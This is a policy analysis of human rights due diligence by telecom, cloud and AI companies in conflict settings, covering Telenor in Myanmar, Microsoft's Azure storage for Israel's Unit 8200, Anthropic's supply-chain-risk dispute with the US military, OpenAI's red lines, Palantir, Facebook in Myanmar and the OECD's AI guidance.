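The Initiative can place a company that falls short under special review and expel it if it does not improve, but it cannot fine the company or compensate its customers. In the 2018–2019 round the board assessed 11 companies and passed them all, including Telenor, which had no exit plan for the coup that followed shortly afterwards. The board was judging effort and improvement, so a pass did not mean a company was ready for a military takeover.

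There is little evidence that membership makes companies refuse shutdown orders. Vodafone, not then a member, obeyed Egypt's order to shut down its network during mass protests in January 2011. Telenor was a member in June 2019, when Myanmar's civilian government ordered operators to cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states. It also obeyed, but published the order and called for service to resume. It did much the same after the coup, until the army made publication too dangerous.

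Membership may therefore help the public learn about a shutdown order without stopping the shutdown. Even this is uncertain, because companies that already favour openness may be more likely to join. Telenor had been working with other operators on these problems since 2013, so its openness cannot simply be credited to the Initiative.

### Safeguards that had to come first

Most of the measures that could have protected Telenor's customers were much easier to take before the coup. The contact point suggested that Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data, taught customers about the risks, planned evacuations, protected local staff by changing how it made decisions, and worked with other companies to build leverage over the army. The table shows why several safeguards became so difficult in 2021.

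| Safeguard | Before entry or in calmer years | After the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on stored data | Keep fewer records, for as short a time as the law allows | Deleting records could have cost employees their lives |
| Rules on interception | Refuse to install equipment until the law provides independent checks | The equipment was ready for use and went to the buyer |
| Protection for staff | Plan evacuations and keep sensitive decisions away from local employees | The army could threaten staff and stop foreigners leaving |
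| Contact with people at risk | Build trust and set up confidential channels | Telenor cited security as a reason to delay talks |
| Plans for a sale or closure | Decide what happens to data and equipment | The army set deadlines and chose who could be the majority owner |

The clearest missed opportunity was to wait for proper rules before installing the interception equipment. Myanmar's government had promised to pass them, but Telenor installed the equipment before it had done so. Telenor might have lost the licence by waiting, which would have been a real loss for people who had no affordable phone service, but it would have faced the choice while it could still decline to enter.

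Telenor says that international standards did not formally call for companies to plan their exit before entering a market until 2022 or 2023. It has a point about 2013, when it won the licence, but in a 2020 report, published months before the coup, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights told companies in conflict areas to plan their exits early. Telenor also doubted that earlier planning would have changed much. The contact point disagreed, and it was surely right about stored data, because the army could not have seized records that Telenor no longer had. Planning would have done less to limit the army's power over the licence, the network and the sale.

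An AI developer faces similar choices before it opens a service in an unstable country. It can decide how long to keep conversations, whether to store them in that country, and whether to employ local staff whom the authorities could threaten. If the government can reach the servers and staff, keeping a promise to protect users may depend on whether an employee is willing to risk prison.

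## What have cloud and AI companies done when armies used their products?

Cloud and AI companies have rarely restricted what armies do with their products, and outside pressure prompted the two best-known exceptions. Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's access to its services in September 2025, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic refused to allow the US military some lawful uses of its models, and the government then barred it from military work. OpenAI has a military agreement with three stated limits, and Palantir openly defends its role in targeting.

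Telenor knew which records it was giving to Myanmar's army, but a cloud company may not know what its customer stores and may have promised not to look.

### Unit 8200's phone recordings

Unit 8200 is an Israeli army unit that intercepts communications, much like the US National Security Agency. In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. It found that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

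By their account, the project took shape in late 2021, when the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure had room for the calls of millions. Engineers from both sides worked together daily on a separate area of the platform, aiming to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

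Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Both accounts may be true, but recording almost everyone also allowed other uses. One officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for an excuse in the recordings.

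A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians, that the relationship was about cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. An intelligence source replied that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had been told about audio files that no longer fitted on the army's servers, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Executives at headquarters may have known less than those at the subsidiary.

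Microsoft could have seen the risk in 2021 without secret information. Its customer was a military intelligence unit, Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory is a standard trigger for heightened due diligence, and the unit said it might move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure. In a conflict analysis, Microsoft would first have asked whom the unit eavesdropped on. The leaked summaries of the meeting with Nadella do not mention Palestinians. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) noted that Microsoft had never disclosed whether it had carried out heightened due diligence on this business.

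### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli army's use of Azure once, after employees and members of the public raised concerns about earlier press reports. It reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that these reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

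Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. But these limits do not explain the mistake, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a comparison of three technology companies by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, suggests a more likely explanation: the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees said the least. Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, and senior executives later had to consider whether staff in Israel had concealed information. A review that depends on interviews with employees will fail if important witnesses keep quiet. Partly for this reason, the UN advises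 hearing from people on different sides of a conflict, but Microsoft described no interviews with Palestinians.

### What Microsoft's own records revealed

Nine days after the August report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company and its investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They never opened the ministry's files.

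The business records contained evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September 2025, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in the ministry. Covington later finished its work without changing its factual findings, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026.

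Microsoft has confirmed less than the journalists reported because nobody listened to the recordings. It has not said what they contained or whether the army used them to choose targets. It acted on evidence that its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, had probably been broken.

A rule against opening customers' files makes sense because hospitals, banks and newspapers could not safely use a cloud whose owner read their data whenever someone made an accusation. But in this case the rule protected an army's privacy and not that of the people on the recordings, who were not Microsoft's customers. Microsoft partly got round this problem by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A supplier could require such an explanation before making a sale.

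However, a customer's own statements are weak evidence. After the August report, the Israeli army said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its records.

Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments. But the evidence he cited came from records Microsoft already had, so the journalists probably helped mainly by showing the company where to look. Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) points out that companies find it much easier to investigate a claim that names a product, a customer and a harm than a general claim that their services cause harm.

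Employees and investors had also put pressure on Microsoft. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI. According to a Verge report reposted by Techyes, No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by employees, later pointed out that the September decision came less than a month after its sit-in at Smith's office. The protests may have made Microsoft respond faster and more firmly. But the company announced no restriction until journalists had published specific allegations, and its investigation followed those allegations closely.

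### Where the data went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, well before Microsoft disabled anything. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, cite intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army responded to the reporters' request for comment. Microsoft's summary also mentions press reports of a planned move to a competitor.

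Microsoft's decision therefore ended its own part in storing the recordings but may not have reduced the surveillance. The fact that there is usually another supplier is a poor excuse for not acting, because moving such a large archive takes an army time and money, and because a company is responsible for its own involvement whatever its rivals do. Still, the case shows how little one supplier can achieve alone. The customer could limit the damage it suffered because other suppliers stayed, whereas in Congo the damage came from many buyers leaving at once.

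Google and Amazon have been less forthcoming than Microsoft. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments, and neither gave a substantive answer. Amazon did not acknowledge the latest letter.

Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military also continued. Abraham, one of the journalists behind the August investigation, had previously reported that dozens of army units bought Azure services and that Microsoft had given the military extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Human Rights Watch and five partner organizations urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. Microsoft says it still supplies the ministry with software, cloud and AI services, including translation, and helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. In 2026 the news agency JNS reported that the ministry was expected to ask to renew its main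 contracts, probably on a smaller scale.

### The five follow-up steps

Microsoft announced five changes in its June 2026 summary. It did not link each one to a particular failure, but most are obviously connected to the Unit 8200 project.

| Change | Connection to Unit 8200 |
|---|---|
| Better human rights checks before national security contracts | Microsoft could have questioned the project in 2021, before building anything |
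| A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States | Staff in Israel may have known things that they did not tell headquarters |
| Periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable and national security uses as circumstances change | The war in Gaza began about two years after the meeting with Nadella |
| More guidance for employees on which uses are acceptable and when to raise questions | Engineers worked with the unit every day |
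| A new channel for reporting concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if employees wish | Employees had taken their objections to public protests |

The change to security clearances could matter a lot because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may be legally barred from telling managers at home what a project is for. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws, so better guidance may not solve this. The company could avoid the problem by refusing projects whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know.

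The periodic reviews come closest to heightened due diligence. In them, Microsoft's human rights team will "reexamine triggers for added due diligence" in conflict-affected areas. The company has not published the triggers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have led to added due diligence on Unit 8200. Microsoft also does not say whether it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it, and the summary contains no plan to compensate or consult the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded.

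The summary omitted another change. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left in May 2026 after headquarters investigated the office's work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The company put Microsoft France in charge of the office. In public, it said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the office's growth (The National, 2026).

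Fear of the law, as well as principle, may have influenced Microsoft. IHRB reports that the servers' location in Europe exposed the company to EU law and alarmed its executives. Unit 8200 had used the servers despite a 2022 warning from Israel's justice ministry, reported by +972 Magazine, that French and German laws requiring companies to check for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

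### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the US military began when the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, demanded new terms that would permit every lawful use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military also used Claude through Palantir, which makes data analysis and targeting software. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

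| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in the Department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
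| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a parallel designation under a different law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the March determination by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Besides ending a contract, the designation stops other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. IHRB notes that the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

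By 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government. The designation remained in force while Anthropic waited for the decision.

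### The case for the Department, and for Anthropic

The Department mainly argues that an army cannot rely on software whose maker might stop it from working. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and trained parameters. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the judgment, reports that this raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working". Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

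Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Two of the three judges were not reassured, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department needs new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but read the 2018 procurement law to mean that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive.

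A democratic argument also supports the Department. Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the American military may do, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own rules, the military could end up following policies that no public body had approved.

Anthropic's best answer is that it only told the Department what it was willing to sell, without trying to govern the military, and that the Department could have bought from someone else. Amodei argued that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. A maker should disclose that kind of defect, and may know more about it than the buyer. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deliberate sabotage and deception, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would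 have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The Department had good reason to worry about losing a critical tool mid-operation, and it was free to stop buying Claude. Barring other contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work is harder to justify. The majority accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" to avoid the delay and cost of examining each contractor's use of it. That is a reason of convenience, and accepting it lets the government threaten companies with a severe penalty in contract negotiations.

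The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The California judge called the parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Washington court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in the other law. But it found that the Department had made the designation under review because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

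### A penalty for asking questions

The Department's reasons for excluding Anthropic included a claim that one of the company's executives had asked whether a contractor used Claude in the Maduro operation. If so, the executive was doing an ordinary part of due diligence. Suppliers that have watched this dispute may conclude that it is safer not to ask how their products are used.

But the Department's fear is also reasonable, because due diligence can end with the supplier withdrawing, and an army that depends on the supplier has to take that possibility seriously. A contract could reduce the conflict by requiring the supplier to give notice before it withdraws and to leave the model unchanged until the notice period ends. The army would then have time to find a replacement, though the supplier would have to tolerate uses it objected to during that period.

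Anthropic's two limits did not come from a published conflict analysis, and they leave out most of the people whom heightened due diligence is supposed to protect. The surveillance limit covers only Americans, but an American military operation is far more likely to endanger people abroad. Microsoft's rule is broader because it forbids mass surveillance of civilians in any country. IHRB points out that Anthropic accepted military work and that the military had used its technology in lethal operations before the dispute. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping to its limits despite serious consequences, but the limits were still too narrow.

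### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI also supplies the Department of War. On 5 May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the military use of their products. OpenAI replied a week later. Anthropic had not responded when Amnesty published OpenAI's reply, according to Amnesty International's *Global*. This leaves outsiders with less information about Anthropic, the company that took the more public stand, though it does not show that Anthropic has no due diligence process.

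In its letter, OpenAI (2026) lists three "red lines" in its agreement with the Department. The Department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. The agreement also prohibits illegal activity. OpenAI says it will add technical safeguards that refuse or redirect prohibited requests, and that its staff embedded with the customer will provide oversight. If it finds a violation, it will "work with the Department to remediate".

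The embedded staff could give OpenAI a much better view of its customer than Microsoft had of Unit 8200. They would also bring the company closer to military operations, which could make it harder to argue that it was only linked to any harm. And they may come to identify with the people they work beside, as Microsoft's engineers in Israel perhaps did. The arrangement will work better if these employees can report to someone outside the project with the power to suspend the service. OpenAI does not mention suspension in the letter.

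It is unclear from the letter why the Department accepted two of OpenAI's red lines that closely resemble limits it refused to accept from Anthropic. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's contract ties these red lines to existing law, so that they rule out little that the Department could lawfully do. Readers cannot check this from the letter because OpenAI does not quote the contract.

OpenAI describes no due diligence specific to conflict, such as analysing a war, setting triggers for closer checks, consulting people where the military operates, or planning an exit. Its safeguards concern types of use, so they would be the same for a peacetime exercise and an invasion. A ban on a type of use is easier to write into a contract and build into a model than a judgement about a conflict, but it can miss harm from permitted uses. For example, translating intercepted messages might cross none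 of the three red lines, yet it could help an army find people to detain without trial.

OpenAI argues more broadly that armies will use AI whatever the company does, and that democracies can use it to protect people and deter attacks. Even if this is right, it only supports selling to democracies in general. Heightened due diligence requires a company to assess how a particular sale would affect a particular conflict, and democracies can also fight unlawfully.

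### Palantir

Palantir has not announced a withdrawal or apologized for its military work. Its Maven Smart System analyses satellite and drone images, flags possible targets and suggests weapons to strike them. IHRB reports that Palantir calls another of its products, Gotham, "an AI-powered kill chain". In January 2024, during the war in Gaza, the company agreed to a "strategic partnership" with Israel. Palantir has said that reports about its involvement are inaccurate and that some of its work began before the war.

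Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, speaks openly about the purpose of its products. He has said the company exists "to scare enemies, and on occasion, kill them". In May 2025, when a protester accused Palantir of killing Palestinians, he answered, "Mostly terrorists. That's true."

A defender of Palantir could reasonably say that countries have a right to defend themselves, that better targeting may spare civilians, and that a company that openly chooses a side is more honest than one that claims to be neutral. But the right to self-defense does not justify every attack, and whether the software spares civilians depends on how an army uses it. Karp also conceded, by saying "mostly", that some of the dead were not terrorists. A company carrying out heightened due diligence would want to know who those people were, how they died and whether its software played a part.

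IHRB concludes that Palantir appears not to have asked such questions. The public evidence doesn't establish this, because Palantir could have asked them privately. It could also complete every step of the procedure and still keep the contract. Press coverage and protests have not led Palantir to announce any restrictions, perhaps because military work is central to its business and its customers may like its candour. Karp has admitted that some employees quit over his support for Israel, and their departure also leaves fewer people inside the company to object.

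### How typical are these cases?

Most technology companies attract less attention, and many do not answer when accused of harm. *Accusations and actions* (2024), by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, covers more than 700 requests the Centre sent to over 300 technology companies between 2013 and 2023, asking them to respond to public allegations. Companies answered 48 per cent of all requests but only 43 per cent of those about harm in conflicts, which made up nearly a third of the total. The overall response rate fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023.

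A reply is a low standard because a company can answer a letter without changing anything. OpenAI's letter to Amnesty would count as a response, and so would a flat denial. A company that doesn't reply may still have acted. But the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre also found that technology companies were largely failing to show publicly that they carried out heightened due diligence. The sample comes from allegations that reached the press or campaign groups, so it provides little evidence about companies whose work for armies never became public.

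Members of the Global Network Initiative answered 60 per cent of requests, compared with 37 per cent for companies that belonged to neither the Initiative nor the UN Global Compact, a UN programme for responsible business. As with Telenor, membership may not be the reason these companies were more open. Microsoft's membership also did not lead it to discover the Unit 8200 recordings before journalists did.

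The Initiative's account suggests that some companies do more than the public sees. At a meeting in early 2026, members said they had staff who assessed conflicts and whose findings informed business decisions. When war breaks out in a previously peaceful place, companies typically start a crisis protocol, and most of those with operations there look after their employees first. Their conflict assessments draw on desk research, including UN reports. This is cheaper and safer than interviewing people on several sides of a conflict, as UN guidance recommends, but it is unlikely to uncover a secret military project.

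The members also discussed what a company should do when it cannot see how a government uses its services. The Initiative advises the company to examine the customer's human rights record and decide whether it has any meaningful way to prevent misuse. Applying that test to Unit 8200 in 2021 might have stopped the project without anyone needing to look at the unit's files.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Cloudflare, an internet security and infrastructure company, protected many Ukrainian government websites from attack. It also resisted calls to cut off Russia, so that people there could still reach outside information. Leaving would have been easier to justify in public, but it would have mainly harmed ordinary Russians.

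The Initiative held its meeting under confidentiality rules and named only a few examples. Companies may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders cannot tell how often an assessment has led one to turn down an army.

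## Does the procedure fit decisions about where and how to release an AI model?

Heightened due diligence works well for a contract with a known customer, such as an interior ministry, because the developer can study the customer and the conflict before signing. It works less well for an app with millions of users, though it can still change how and when the developer launches. It works worst for open weights, because most of the steps assume that a company can watch what happens and adjust. Frontier developers already restrict their releases, mainly because of what a model can do or which government might gain from it. Their public rules give little sign that they consider whether a country is close to war.

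### How developers decide now

In June 2026, OpenAI's list of places where people may use its chatbot, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, included Myanmar, Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen, Somalia, Libya, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all of which would clearly call for heightened due diligence. It omitted China, Russia, Iran and Syria. OpenAI gives no criteria, so outsiders have to guess at its reasons. All four omitted countries have long faced American sanctions or export restrictions, which explains the pattern better than conflict does. The entry for Ukraine adds "with certain exceptions", probably because American sanctions cover regions that Russia occupies.

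Serving a country at war can be justified. People in Sudan may need medical information or translation more than people in Sweden do, and a careful conflict analysis could well lead OpenAI to keep serving them. But nothing in the list suggests that OpenAI did such an analysis or offers the service in Sudan on different terms.

Anthropic also restricts access to Claude based on who owns the customer. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if businesses based in an unsupported country, such as China, own more than half of it. Anthropic reasons that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to improve rival models.

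The ownership rule does depend on conditions in a country, because it is based on what a government can make companies do. But Anthropic presents it as a way to protect the United States and its allies, and does not discuss the people who live under such governments. A developer could use nearly the same check for heightened due diligence, to find out whether the army owns a logistics firm in Yangon instead of whether a Chinese group owns a subsidiary in Singapore.

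Usage policies limit what customers do with a model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to follow the company's usage policy and its rules on supported regions. These policies mostly ban kinds of use, such as making weapons, in every country. A developer may give only selected organizations access to the riskiest capabilities. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a model with strong hacking skills to organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. By mid-2026, Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

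Frontier safety frameworks deal with the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that guides what the company develops and releases. The first version, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026 and had updated it four more times by July, including a May revision to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that helps someone make such a weapon is dangerous wherever that person lives, so it makes sense to apply the same threshold in every country.

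Anthropic also delayed models over safeguards in autumn 2026. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Neither decision concerned a particular country, but both show that a developer can hold back its main product over a safety concern while competitors keep working. Six weeks would be enough for a desk-based conflict analysis of the riskiest countries, though not for the two years of community work that the Colombian companies did.

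The most drastic recent restriction on who could use a model came from a government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using that model and another, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Access began returning on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The government cited national security, and conditions in the users' countries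 played no part.

| Control | What it mainly depends on | Does conflict in a country matter? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's country list | Unpublished criteria; the pattern fits sanctions and export restrictions | Not visibly |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Which government can put pressure on the customer's owner | Only as a security threat to the United States and its allies |
| Usage policies | The kind of use | Mostly not; the same bans apply everywhere |
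| Project Glasswing | The model's hacking skills and the organization's role | No |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards against them | No |
| The June 2026 order | The model's capabilities and the user's nationality | No |

### Facebook in Myanmar

These controls would probably have missed the best-known case of a technology product making a conflict worse. Facebook became the main source of news in Myanmar before the company had an office there or more than a few staff who could read Burmese. Cheap mobile service arrived in 2014, when Telenor and a Qatari operator launched there. By 2018 about 18 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, and a UN fact-finding mission wrote that for most users Facebook was the internet.

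Facebook had an early warning in July 2014, when a false accusation of rape spread on the platform and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. Officials struggled to reach anyone at the company. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, and that in August 2018 the company still had no employees in Myanmar.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalist monks had spent years using Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The UN mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR and accepted its conclusion that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The army had persecuted the Rohingya long before most people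 in Myanmar had a phone, and the mission did not establish how much of the violence resulted from Facebook posts. It called for an independent study.

The UN's triggers for heightened due diligence would have helped in Myanmar, because the country had a record of atrocities, an army outside civilian control and open hate speech against a minority. A threshold for dangerous capabilities would not have helped, because posting and sharing are harmless in most places. Facebook could have prepared at modest cost by hiring Burmese-speaking reviewers and giving local groups a quick way to report dangerous posts.

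The comparison between Facebook and an AI developer has limits. Facebook spread users' posts to millions of people and chose which to promote, while a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time. Propaganda written with an AI model would usually spread on someone else's platform, where the developer might never see it. An AI developer therefore needs local knowledge even more, because it will get fewer warnings from its own service.

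### What the OECD asks of AI developers

The OECD released its guidance for AI companies, *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, at a summit in India in February 2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a page from Australia's national contact point (AusNCP). The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD says that all its member governments, 17 partner governments and the European Union back it. It covers suppliers such as cloud companies, AI developers, and businesses that use AI. The OECD counts a company as a developer however it distributes its software, including as open source.

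The OECD's guidance applies the usual steps of due diligence to AI, and much of its advice concerns release. The OECD suggests that a developer release a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges and, before launch, write a response plan that names who can order a correction. The developer can also check customers' identities, limit how much they generate, decline to work with risky groups and suspend the system. After a sale, it can press a customer by withholding updates, support or access to servers.

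The OECD's guidance mentions conflict zones once, listing them with places that have high levels of corruption or abuse as examples of risky settings. The OECD does not set out a heightened version of the procedure for conflict zones or ask developers to analyse how a product might affect a war. Its nearest advice is to consider staying out of, or leaving, "contexts where human rights cannot be respected". A developer could follow all of the guidance without studying the conflict in a country it serves. But the OECD tells companies to read the guidance together with its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which call for enhanced due diligence in armed conflict. Developers therefore have a general expectation to meet but no practical advice on how to meet it.

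OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for stronger text, was disappointed that the OECD's guidance doesn't list AI's many harms to people and the environment or point out where other AI standards are weak, particularly on consulting people and providing remedy. It also criticizes the guidance for leaving out governments as users of AI and possible "mis-users" in repressive regimes. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's due diligence steps to AI and stresses talking to the people affected.

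The complaint about governments is the most serious for release decisions in conflicts. It is slightly overstated, because the OECD mentions law enforcement and intelligence agencies as kinds of users, and warns developers against letting AI help to repress peaceful protest. But in its main example of a company contributing to harm, an employer uses an AI surveillance system against workers organizing a union, and no example shows a developer how to handle a security ministry. The OECD has a better defence against the complaint about missing harms. It says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that the text would not go out of date.

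### Dangerous places and dangerous capabilities

A model that can summarize ten thousand messages in an hour is an office tool in Denmark, but it could help police make arrests in a country where they are looking for protest organizers. A safety framework built around catastrophic risks would not stop the model's release in either country, while heightened due diligence would lead the developer to examine the second country.

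If a model could help design a pathogen, its most dangerous user may live far from any conflict, and a developer that concentrated on war zones would miss that person. Heightened due diligence and a safety framework therefore cannot replace each other, but a developer could combine them by using conditions in a country to decide where to look and the model's capabilities to decide what to look for. For example, if a new version became fluent in a language spoken in a war zone, the developer would review that country again, even if conditions there had not changed.

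The UN checklist would flag almost every country, so Easterday's tiers suit release decisions better. A developer that serves 150 countries might study ten closely, watch another thirty for warning signs, and rely on its ordinary rules elsewhere.

The relevant location is where people could get hurt, which may not be where the customer is. Israel's Unit 8200 stored Palestinians' phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. A propaganda team in a peaceful capital could write posts for a war in a neighboring country. A developer that screened accounts only by the user's location would miss both cases.

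### One customer or millions of users

A developer that sells a model under contract knows who the customer is and can investigate it before signing. If the customer is a ministry, the developer can look up its record, ask what it wants the model for and interview people who have dealt with it. In the OECD's union example, the supplier contributed to the harm because its product was likely to be harmful in its intended use and lacked safeguards, and because the customer already had a bad record. In a variation, a university buys the same system to study productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The OECD does not consider the supplier to have contributed here, because the supplier had no reason to expect the misuse.

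By that reasoning, a developer that sells to an interior ministry known for jailing critics would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee abuse. A developer whose consumer app helps an unknown militia member write a threat could make that claim much more credibly.

A developer cannot investigate millions of users one by one. The OECD acknowledges that a general-purpose system may connect a company to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, and advises companies to start with the areas of greatest risk. It also suggests an escalation system, in which staff examine the sales that meet certain criteria and let the rest through. A developer might flag every order from a security agency in a high-risk country, and every customer whose request volume suddenly grows a hundredfold.

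Consultation also has to change. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may only be able to consult people about a specific product when the risk is high. A launch in a country close to war would be high-risk. The developer could not ask all its future users, but it could ask journalists, doctors, women's groups and representatives of rival communities how people might use the app and what could go wrong.

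Identity checks can also endanger users in a conflict. They may keep out a sanctioned militia, but they create a list of everyone who uses the service and what each person asked. Telenor's customers suffered because the company had records that the army could demand. A developer may protect ordinary users in a dangerous country better by collecting less information about them and checking identity only for customers who want to process data in bulk.

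### What the developer can see after release

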